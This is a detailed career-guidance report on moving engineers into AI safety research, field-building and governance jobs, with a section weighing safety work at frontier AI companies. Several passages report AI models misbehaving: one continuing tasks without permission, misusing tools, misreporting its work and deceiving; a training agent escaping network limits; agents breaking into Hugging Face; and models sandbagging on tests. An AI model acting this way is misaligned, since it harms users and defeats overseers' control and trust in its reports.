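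But the field may be growing much faster than 25%. Coefficient Giving expects to spend almost three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and FAR.AI plans to double its research staff within a year. A field of 2,500 people would need to grow by about 52% in a year to have a post of some kind for all 1,560 fellows. Growth like that is possible with so much new money, but there would still be far fewer research posts than fellows.

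This is hard to reconcile with 80% of alumni working in the field, unless much of that work is independent research, study or another fellowship. The 80% figure also covers people who finished when they had far fewer fellows to compete with. Zurek doubts that the share across all the advanced fellowships is much above 80%, and thinks it could be lower, particularly for short or remote programmes. An engineer who finishes an average fellowship in 2027 should expect worse odds than MATS's early alumni had.

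### Too few people to supervise

The employers and funders whom MATS interviewed said that each senior researcher can supervise only a few junior people before the quality of the work drops, and that more money doesn't quickly raise this limit. If an organisation has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, a new grant could pay for a thirteenth junior, but nobody would have time to train that person.

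This is why employers want people who can already work alone, and why they rely so heavily on references from trusted colleagues. An engineer who would be an excellent researcher after two years of good supervision may therefore get no offers. People who never get a first job also can't become the senior researchers who could train the next group, which prolongs the shortage.

Supervision isn't the limit everywhere. Some larger organisations had people free to manage new staff, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.

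The interviewees had six suggestions for improving the programmes. Some wanted to watch candidates for longer under realistic conditions, because three months often isn't enough to tell whether a fellow can work independently or only performs well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. An employed engineer might be able to do a trial that short while on leave.

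Employers would also like every mentor to fill in a standard evaluation of their fellows, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. They learn little from ordinary academic references, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. For technical fellows, they suggest practice in a large shared codebase, which experienced engineers usually have already. They also suggest placements in government or policy organisations for governance fellows, and broader teaching on subjects such as forecasting and the economics of computing power.

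Most of these ideas would help employers recognise people who need little supervision, but would do much less to increase the number of supervisors. An engineer can use the third suggestion now by asking a mentor for a reference that gives an example of each of the four qualities.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes some easier ways to help people who narrowly miss a fellowship. Programmes could tell them how close they came, list similar programmes in the rejection email, or let them go straight to another programme's interview stage. Zurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so some of these applicants could presumably have had a place.

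### Jobs that stay hard to fill

Research management is the best match for an engineer with management experience, and it eases the shortage of supervision. The fellows in MATS's 2024 extension valued research managers for keeping them accountable, helping them set priorities and improving their relationships with mentors. MATS concluded that the managers should do more project planning, because fellows tended to get absorbed in hands-on tasks and lose track of deadlines.

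Anyone who has managed a software team for a few years has done most of this. They may not know the research well enough to notice when an experiment can't answer the question it is supposed to answer. One modest research project of their own would probably teach them much of that, and would show an employer that they understand the work.

Running a training programme draws on similar experience. Kairos, the nonprofit behind SPAR, trained more than 600 people in its first year. SPAR offered over 130 projects in spring 2026, each with its own mentor, applicants and deadlines. When Kairos advertised for someone to lead SPAR, it called experience managing operational or programme teams a strong plus. The new head would probably manage at least two people within a year.

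**Senior operations jobs** are a less certain fit. Zurek draws on unpublished data and interviews which suggest that heads of operations and chiefs of staff are particularly scarce. An organisation may be unable to grow without one, so filling that post can make several research hires possible. Employers usually have to choose between committed people with little experience and experienced people with little interest in AI risk.

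An engineering manager who cares about the problem and has helped a company grow from 10 people to 60 could offer both. They would know how to hire, set up teams and replace improvised processes that no longer work, but would probably know much less about payroll, contracts and accounts. Organisations can recruit finance and legal specialists from outside the field, so a larger one may not need its head of operations to have those skills, but a small one may need one person to do everything.

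**Grantmakers** are even rarer. In a post that Zurek cites, Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 work on AI safety worldwide. Even if there are 60, the $1 billion Coefficient alone expects to spend in 2026 comes to nearly $17 million per grantmaker. Funders are hiring quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period.

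Opinions differ on how much experience the job needs. 80,000 Hours recommends becoming an expert in the field first, perhaps by rising to a management job at an AI company. But Hazell's first full-time AI safety job after graduate school was at Coefficient, and his former colleague Jake Mendel says even junior grantmakers can help develop its strategy for technical research. A governance grantmaker told Zurek that experienced outsiders don't always do well, and that it is usually better to hire someone young who shares the funder's aims and let them learn. This grantmaker had started young, which may have affected their view.

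An engineering manager could help evaluate technical grants. Much of the job is judging whether a team can build what it proposes with its people and budget, and a manager who has watched several projects fail should be good at that. Judging whether a project is worth doing, or whether another group is already doing it better, is harder and requires knowing the research well.

Zurek also suspects a shortage of people to lead organisations, but found no solid data. The shortage could be hard to see from outside, because when a leader leaves, a researcher may take over out of a sense of duty, and the post then looks filled.

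These jobs can be hard to get even though employers struggle to fill them. Zurek has heard that many operations and field-building openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Most programmes train researchers, so personal connections seem to be the most promising way in, which puts outsiders at a disadvantage.

Zurek got into the field through Astra's field-building track, which provided a mentor and six months to learn the job full time. An engineering manager who can't leave work for that long could offer to run the planning for a part-time research project. At least one mentor in the field could then see how they manage people.

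## How do engineers move into governance and policy work?

Engineers usually move into governance through a funded placement or a research fellowship, because most of them know the technology but not how governments work. The best-paid placements pay nearly as much as an ordinary engineering job. But many of the jobs are closed to foreigners, and in late 2026 the American and British testing institutes were advertising almost no technical posts.

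### Where engineering knowledge counts

Testing models for a government is the closest of these jobs to ordinary engineering. In the United States, this happens mainly at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can see what the underlying model can do. One team at the center measures how well models find and exploit software flaws, and another tries to hijack AI agents and writes guidance on how to secure them.

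Writing technical standards involves less code and more negotiation. CAISI has advertised for a computer scientist to develop guidelines on evaluation methods, security and the protocols that AI agents use. The job called for skill in negotiating technical issues, presenting ideas persuasively and managing a document from first draft to publication. An engineer who has gotten a controversial change accepted into a large open-source project has done something similar.

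Technical advisers in a legislature read draft bills, brief members and prepare hearings. They can also spot a definition that won't do what a bill's sponsors want. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

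Export controls on AI chips need people who understand hardware. One proposal is location verification, which would help officials notice when someone has smuggled a chip abroad. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An engineer would have to make sure nobody could extract the signing key and send the reply from a different machine.

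Related methods might let countries check whether others are keeping to an agreement on AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has offered newcomers mentors in both subjects, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*.

Frontier AI companies also need people to write their safety policies, which set out how the company will test a model and what it will do if the results are bad. The writers have to know what the company's engineers could realistically do in the weeks before a launch. Some people outside the companies also influence these policies. GovAI, a think tank, says its visiting scholars have informed companies' safety frameworks.

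### From a bill to an inspection

Applying a short legal requirement can take a lot of engineering. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, and again after a substantial modification. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

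Suppose an engineer has to turn the cyber part into a procedure that an inspector can follow. "Serious cyber threat" is too vague to test, so the engineer starts with a specific case, in which someone with basic programming skills uses the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its files. Security specialists divide the attack into stages and build tasks for each stage on simulated networks. The draft rule requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 30% of the tasks, a figure invented for this example.

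The engineer then works out how many tasks the test needs. If a model completes 4 out of 20, its true success rate could be from about 6% to 44%, so the inspector can't tell whether the rate is over the limit. If it completes 40 out of 200, the range narrows to about 15–26%, which is clearly under the limit.

A developer could get a low score by allowing the model few attempts or leaving its refusals on. The procedure therefore specifies the computing budget, tools and number of attempts, and requires testing a version of the model without safeguards. The inspector also reads a sample of transcripts to check whether the model cheated, or recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

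The inspector must also confirm that the tested model is the one going on sale. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, changes if anything in the file changes. The developer could submit the hash of the model's parameters at the test and again at release. But companies often compress a model before release, which changes the hash, so the procedure needs a shorter test for compressed versions.

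"Substantial modification" is harder to define. An inspector can check the amount of extra training from computing logs, but a little training sometimes adds a lot of capability, and giving a model a new tool requires no training. The engineer might require developers to rerun the 200 tasks whenever they add a tool or train the model further by more than 1% of the original amount. A full review would follow only if the score rose by ten percentage points.

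Testing also has to fit the deadline, because the bill would allow release if the government didn't finish its review in time. A test that took 70 days would be useless, so the engineer might aim to finish testing by day 20 and leave ten days for writing recommendations.

Finally, two teams that didn't help draft the procedure apply it to the same model. If one reports 24% and the other 37%, the instructions leave too much to judgement. Lawyers, companies and the agency will then want changes, and the engineer has to know which to accept. Raising the limit from 30% to 33% might do little harm, but letting developers choose the tasks would ruin the test.

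### What technical candidates lack

Many engineers would struggle at that last stage, judging by what employers told MATS in interviews in late 2025. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how a proposal becomes policy. Governance work consists largely of explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports. MATS found that social skills separated successful candidates from others with equally strong analytical ability. The successful ones could also build relationships with people who disagreed with them, accept partial wins and keep going through frustrating processes.

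Employers recommended placements in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. They considered these far more valuable than policy projects done alone, because much of the knowledge is tacit and placements build relationships that lead to jobs.

The history of one bill illustrates the tacit knowledge involved in policy work. In June 2026, two members of Congress published a 269-page draft AI law that would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. They split it into 11 bills, each for the committee responsible for its subject, and put the rules on catastrophic risk into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An engineer working alone could write excellent safety rules in a form that no single committee could pass, while someone in a congressional office would probably hear about the problem in the first week.

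A solo project can still help an engineer get a placement. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, requires a policy memo with each application, so it's worth writing one good memo before applying. Spending six months on a long report without talking to anyone who might use it is much harder to justify.

The public evidence on governance hiring is thin. MATS did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. The most comprehensive public account that Zurek found dates from 2023, and she is less certain about governance than about any other part of the job market. Newer, unpublished data suggest a strong need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships connected with the field and guesses that they produce several hundred graduates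 a year. At least a few of these fellowships didn't fill all their places, possibly because they had too few suitable applicants.

### Placements in Washington

The Horizon Fellowship places people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Applicants need no policy experience but generally need to know a lot about their technology, according to the 2027 announcement in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). People with less than three years' experience and no doctorate can go only to think tanks. Fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, then choose a host in April and May. Nearly all find one, and they usually start in the summer.

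Over 90% of Horizon's alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government. As with MATS, nobody knows how many would have done so anyway.

Horizon has also drawn criticism because donors pay for people who then work on government policy. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest. Horizon has defended the programme, but an engineer who takes a placement should expect colleagues to ask who pays them.

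TechCongress places people only in Congress. Fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress works and another three finding an office to take them, which all 95 so far have done. They do much the same work as other congressional staff, and TechCongress warns that they rarely get a law passed. According to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, about a third of fellows stay in government afterwards, a third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy. An engineer could therefore try the work for a year and still return to industry.

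Horizon has two other programmes for people at different stages. Its *AI Rapid Response Fellowship* places people with relevant experience in executive branch offices as quickly as possible, according to Opportunity Desk. The Career Accelerator runs online from September to May and pairs each participant with a policy mentor, as La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) reports. The accelerator is the better choice for an employed engineer who isn't yet sure about policy.

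### Research fellowships

Research fellowships are shorter than placements and end with a report or a practical project. GovAI runs one in Washington and two in London. Fellows on the London research track choose their own question, while those on the applied track take on projects from organisations such as AISI and FAR.AI. The applied track may suit an engineering manager better. GovAI selects its Washington fellows through a written application, a 20-minute reasoning test, a paid work test and an interview, according to its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*.

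IAPS plans to take up to 45 fellows in spring 2027, and they can work remotely after two weeks in Washington. More than half of the last cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks. Severin Field, a past fellow who had been an engineer at Intel and a MATS fellow, contributed to a report on democratic oversight of AI. MATS also has a policy and governance track, on the same terms as its technical ones.

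The table gives the latest terms. The early-career and mid-career pay come from TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* and *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, and GovAI's London pay comes from After School Africa's *GovAI UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track (£12,000 Salary)*.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior | 6 months | $78,000 a year, plus $17,000 for benefits | Usually under 3 years' experience |
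| Horizon, fellow | 12 months, renewable | $130,000 a year, plus $17,000 for benefits | Usually 3 or more years' experience, or a doctorate |
| Horizon, senior | 12 months, renewable | At least $190,000 a year, plus $17,000 for benefits | Usually 12 or more years' experience |
| TechCongress, early career | January–October 2027 | $6,500 a month | US citizens with 2–6 years' experience |
| TechCongress, mid-career | January–December 2027 | $96,750 a year | US citizens with 8 or more years' experience |
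| GovAI, Washington | 3 months | $21,000 in total | People with the right to work in the US |
| GovAI, London | 3 months | £12,000 in total | Applicants from any country |
| IAPS | 22 February–14 May 2027 | $18,000 or $24,000 in total, plus $3,000 in Washington or London | People in most countries, if remote |

TechCongress also accepts people eligible for DACA, a programme for some immigrants who came to the United States as children. It counts graduate study as experience and considers people with seven years' experience for either level.

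An engineer earning $150,000 would take almost no pay cut as a Horizon fellow, but would lose close to half their pay by joining TechCongress at the early-career level. Horizon is the better offer for someone with a mortgage who qualifies for both.

Short courses aimed at engineers are harder to find. BlueDot's week-long course on AI strategy is a reasonable start. GovAI has a free 12-week evening programme on American AI policy, but it is for people who already work in government or at think tanks, so an engineer would need to get a job there first.

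### Working directly for a government

In the United Kingdom, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by being Commonwealth citizens or having settled status. A Brazilian engineer with no British residence rights could therefore test models at AISI but probably not take a policy job there.

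AISI pays technical staff a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", and contributes 28.97% of the base salary to their pension. Someone with a £60,000 base and a £40,000 allowance would get about £17,400 a year towards a pension, which is generous but well short of the £29,000 they might expect on the full £100,000. The Alan Turing Institute pays much less. It advertised an AI security job in 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465.

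In the United States, CAISSI employs only citizens, who work in person in Washington or San Francisco. On 30 September 2026, all six of its teams reported that they weren't hiring. But when CAISI advertised for technical staff under its old name, it used special hiring powers because of a "severe shortage of candidates".

That notice required at least a year of fairly senior experience in AI research or software, and applicants couldn't substitute a degree for it. New staff had to pass a drug test and might face a one-year trial period, after which they would lose their jobs unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them served the public interest.

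The institute has also had an unsettled year. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that its director resigned after three months. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. An engineer considering a job there should ask who they would report to and whether that is likely to change.

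Engineers can enter governance and policy work indirectly. CAISSI's applied systems team takes research associates through the National Academies, which considers applications in February and August. CAISSI's parent agency also works with people employed by universities. George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) advertises one such job in AI evaluation.

**In the European Union**, the main employer is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most general AI models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission normally hires only citizens of member states, and most of this work is in Brussels. European engineers may have an advantage, since leaders of safety organisations told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to find European citizens who know about AI. Some people from GovAI's network have worked at the AI Office, so GovAI's London fellowship is a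 plausible first step.

### Clearance and slow hiring

Security clearance excludes some people who meet every other requirement. CAISI has advertised a cyber job that required a current top-secret clearance, which Americans can't get on their own because an employer or agency has to sponsor it. AISI's lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. At least one of its 2026 adverts mentioned five years, so applicants need to check the requirement for each job. TechCongress fellows don't need a clearance, although committees that handle classified material may be reluctant to take fellows without one.

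Clearance also slows hiring. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Placements are slow too, with Horizon's applicants waiting about ten months between the deadline and a summer start, and TechCongress applicants about six. Engineers are better off keeping their current jobs while they wait for clearance or a placement.

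An engineer who chooses governance work in December 2026 has just missed most application deadlines. TechCongress reopens applications in summer 2027. MATS opens applications for its next programme on 17 December, so it may be the quickest option.

It may also be the best one for many foreigners in the United States. An Indian engineer in Seattle on an H-1B visa can't join TechCongress or CAISI, and GovAI and IAPS don't sponsor visas for their Washington fellowships. MATS can arrange a J-1 visa for its program in Berkeley. The engineer could also apply to AISI in London when it next has technical openings, or join IAPS remotely from India if IAPS can employ people there.

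### If Congress creates a regulator

Three bills before Congress could create much more of this work, though none was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Bill | Status | Who would test the models |
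|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| MONITOR Act | New bill from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | Original version in a House committee since July; revised in November | Independent organisations |

Who could get the testing jobs would depend on whether the government or independent organisations did the testing. Federal evaluators would probably have to be citizens, and many would need security clearance. Independent organisations could hire more widely, although Josh Gottheimer, one of the American AI Security Act's sponsors, argues that they lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews.

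No bill is likely to produce jobs quickly. This Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto what they pass, and in September he dismissed AI leaders' calls for a slowdown, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so even if it passed in March 2027, companies wouldn't face most of its requirements until September 2028. The regulator would have to start hiring well before then, though.

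There seem to be no published estimates of how many engineers such a regulator would need. If AISI's size is a fair guide, an American regulator and a few independent testers might together employ several hundred engineers. That would be a big change for a field that probably fills fewer than a thousand jobs a year.

Some demand could arrive sooner. The White House's task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) point out in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may also act before Congress does. A recent IAPS fellow worked on implementing state AI safety laws. An engineer who wants any of these jobs would do well to learn to build and check evaluations, which existing institutes and safety organisations need whether or not Congress acts.

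## Does a safety job at a frontier AI company reduce the risk?

Safety research or security work at a frontier AI company probably reduces the risk from AI if the company acts on the results, but an ordinary training or product job there probably increases it. Both claims are hard to test because nobody can see how the industry would have developed without people worried about safety. Events in the second half of 2026 provide a little evidence. Safety tests stopped OpenAI from releasing a major model, while forecasters think Anthropic's best-known delay will slow dangerous AI by only a few days.

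### The case for

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the usual case for these jobs. Safety staff have stronger models, more computing power and better tools for experiments than outsiders, and they know more about the company's plans. For example, a research engineer may want to know why a model behaves better when it recognises a test. An outsider can usually only send prompts to the finished product. An insider may be able to examine copies saved during training, find when the behaviour first appeared and rerun that stage with different data.

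Methods developed inside a company can also reach products quickly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give answers they prefer. It began as a way to make models do what people want, and it has helped developers control the models they sell.

Staff who write a company's safety rules work alongside the people who have to follow them, and other companies may copy the rules. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy" influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both produced something similar within a year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is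 plausible, but Amodei runs Anthropic, which benefits if people believe it.

Engineers also learn a lot from their colleagues that they can use elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives two examples from OpenAI. Jade Leung, its former governance lead, is now chief technology officer of AISI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

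### The case against

Safety work can make AI more profitable, and so speed up the race to build it. For example, a customer will give a coding agent more access if it rarely deletes the wrong files. Training models on human feedback made them easier to control but also more useful, and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, though people in the field disagree strongly about which research does.

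*Several promising software engineers have asked me* makes a different objection, that one more researcher won't improve the odds much. The leading companies spend most of their resources on making AI more capable, and no company has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people. An engineer who did discover something important might have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere.

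The job can also affect the engineer. Colleagues who are relaxed about the danger can gradually make a newcomer more relaxed, without giving any good arguments. Pay that rewards people for staying makes it harder to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise the company.

A good safety team also makes its employer look more responsible, which helps the company recruit. Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”*. But his field was pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic's reputation had helped it hire someone to do capabilities work.

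Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top works better for a company that is ahead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is pushing its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, even the best practices are far from good enough.

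80,000 Hours considers "someone else would do it anyway" a weak defense of taking a harmful job, since the person who gets the offer is probably better at the work than the runner-up and so would do more harm. Anyone who does accept this defense should also accept that the runner-up for a safety job would do nearly as much good as the person hired.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers flagged its behaviour in safety tests, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

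OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that safety staff can affect what a company releases. But it was a fairly easy case, because the same faults would have annoyed customers, who don't want a coding agent that says it has run the tests when it hasn't. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, since Astra had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks (quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI Shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

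It isn't clear who made the final decision, whether anyone senior argued for releasing the model, or whether OpenAI kept using it internally. The company planned to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so users waited only weeks for a successor.

Holding back a model that customers would be happy with is a harder test of a company's concern about safety. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost a large part of a several-month lead as a result. That is his own estimate, but the delay is better evidence than Astra that concern about safety can outweigh revenue.

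### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's delay in starting training will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company will presumably have better methods when it starts training.

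Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this to matter more. Keeping the promise throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent confirmation.

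None of these figures measures how much safer Anthropic makes its systems in the meantime. Better security could reduce the risk a lot without slowing Anthropic if it stops another government from stealing a model. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others. That is a big change, even if Glass.ai's March count of 119 safety staff was too low.

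Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month, and it released new products throughout the autumn. Even this critic believes some delay took place, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

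WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may not show that restraint is good for business. The article also cites a METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a company can take safety more seriously and still be speeding up.

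It is also hard to tell how much the safety staff influenced the delay. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders, so the pressure didn't come only from junior staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), but the letter didn't ask them to stop anything.

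In September, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, workers at several companies urged their executives to pause. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his first essay calling for slower development. The timing is consistent with staff pressure, but he may also have been responding to OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face in July, or have been planning the essay for some time.

### Who left and who stayed

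Coxon said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was behaving responsibly. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to race because someone less careful would otherwise win. The Hugging Face attack added to his worries, and he described his decision as mostly a gradual emotional process until something "snapped".

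Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company but said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) names two others who spoke up without resigning, Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind.

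These statements are evidence that not everyone who joins a frontier company comes to play down the danger. They don't show how many do, because people who have slowly stopped worrying have no reason to announce it. Coxon worked on capabilities, so his resignation is better evidence about that work than about safety jobs.

Several senior people left OpenAI's "superalignment" team in spring 2024, citing a lack of support. The team reportedly hadn't received the computing power OpenAI had pledged. An engineer who joined it a few months earlier could have had an excellent manager and an important research question but still been unable to run the experiments.

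Leaving can also have an effect. Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and members of Congress from both parties called for investigations. But an employee can resign only once, and the tenth such resignation will probably get much less attention. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged employees who stay to think about how to use their leverage.

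### Three jobs at the same company

80,000 Hours gives different advice for different jobs within companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, though people often talk about working at one of them as a single choice. It last rewrote its guide in August 2024, when Koehler (2024) explained that the previous year's events had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about these companies. The guide's comparisons of particular companies are now badly out of date, but its advice about types of work has aged better.

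Safety research seems worth recommending to people who suit it, and some of these jobs may be among the most useful anywhere. The strongest objection is that a company may ignore the findings or use them mainly to improve its product. This objection applies less to research on how models hide sabotage than to work on making a chatbot follow instructions more closely, which would probably happen anyway for commercial reasons.

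The case for security engineering is stronger. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful systems does good regardless of how responsible the company is, because a stolen model could end up with someone worse. The main objection is that security also protects the company's lead, which helps it keep racing. That seems a smaller problem than letting criminals or hostile governments copy the model.

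Production safety is close to security, and an incident at OpenAI shows what it can achieve. In September 2026, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The engineers who built the monitor made it possible to stop the run. An engineer who cut the delay between the alarm and the shutdown to five minutes would give a more dangerous agent much less time to do damage.

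80,000 Hours advises people to avoid general engineering, such as building training systems, making models run faster or adding product features, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them succeed. It thinks building bigger models accelerates progress most, and that work on applications does so less directly. In August 2026, its job board listed 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy or security.

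*80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argues that OpenAI had behaved badly enough to lose the free publicity of being listed, and that people should be less optimistic about safety jobs at any large AI company. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* says that some jobs listed under safety looked more like lobbying or engineering support. 80,000 Hours kept OpenAI's safety jobs on its board because it thought talented people could still do good in them, even if the company put capabilities work first. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder has family ties to Anthropic's leadership.

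Others think the advice is too cautious. One person 80,000 Hours quotes anonymously points out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. One more capabilities researcher would add only a tiny fraction to that number, but might learn enough to become a leader in safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify almost anything. The argument is also weaker in 2026, because there may be much less time left to switch to safety.

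### The recruit who took a capabilities job

In late 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote a post calling for more founders and field-builders in AI safety. Someone who had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute run recruiting workshops between 2018 and 2020 replied. This recruiter remembered having the clearest effect on a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left intending to work on it. A few months later, the participant quit a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still doing it at the time of the reply.

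The story shows that persuading someone that AI is important can backfire, but not how often this happens. The recruiter picked the most obvious case, and quieter successes are easier to forget. The participant might have gone to OpenAI anyway, since many engineers did in those years. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

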